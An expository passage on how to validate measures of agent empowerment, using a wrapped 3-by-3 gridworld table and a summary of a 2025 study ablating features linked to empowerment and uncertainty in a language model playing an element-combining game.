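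A researcher can also test a measure by weakening the agent's control in known steps. Suppose an agent moves at random on a 3-by-3 grid whose edges wrap around, and the environment replaces a growing share of its moves with random ones. Over a long episode, the agent's empowerment and the entropy of its position, in nats, are as follows.

| Moves replaced | Empowerment | Entropy of position |
|---|---|---|
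| None | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| All | 0 | 2.20 |

The entropy of the agent's position never reflects the loss of control. The entropy of the particles' positions in TwoRoom would work better in this test, because an agent whose tag action keeps failing leaves more particles moving. The test would then show how much control the agent has to lose before the measure reflects it.

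Intervening on a model can break more than the researcher intended. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) studied a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. "Empowerment" there means how many further discoveries an element is likely to lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. Most of the 2024 language models they tested gave empowerment almost no weight when choosing elements, while human players gave it more. Pan and colleagues then found a feature inside one model that correlated with empowerment at 0.55. When they set this feature to zero, the model gave empowerment even less weight, which is better evidence than the correlation that the feature affects its choices. But when they zeroed the feature that correlated most closely with uncertainty, most of the model's moves became invalid.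 Too few valid moves were left to show whether the model had stopped taking uncertainty into account or had lost the ability to play.
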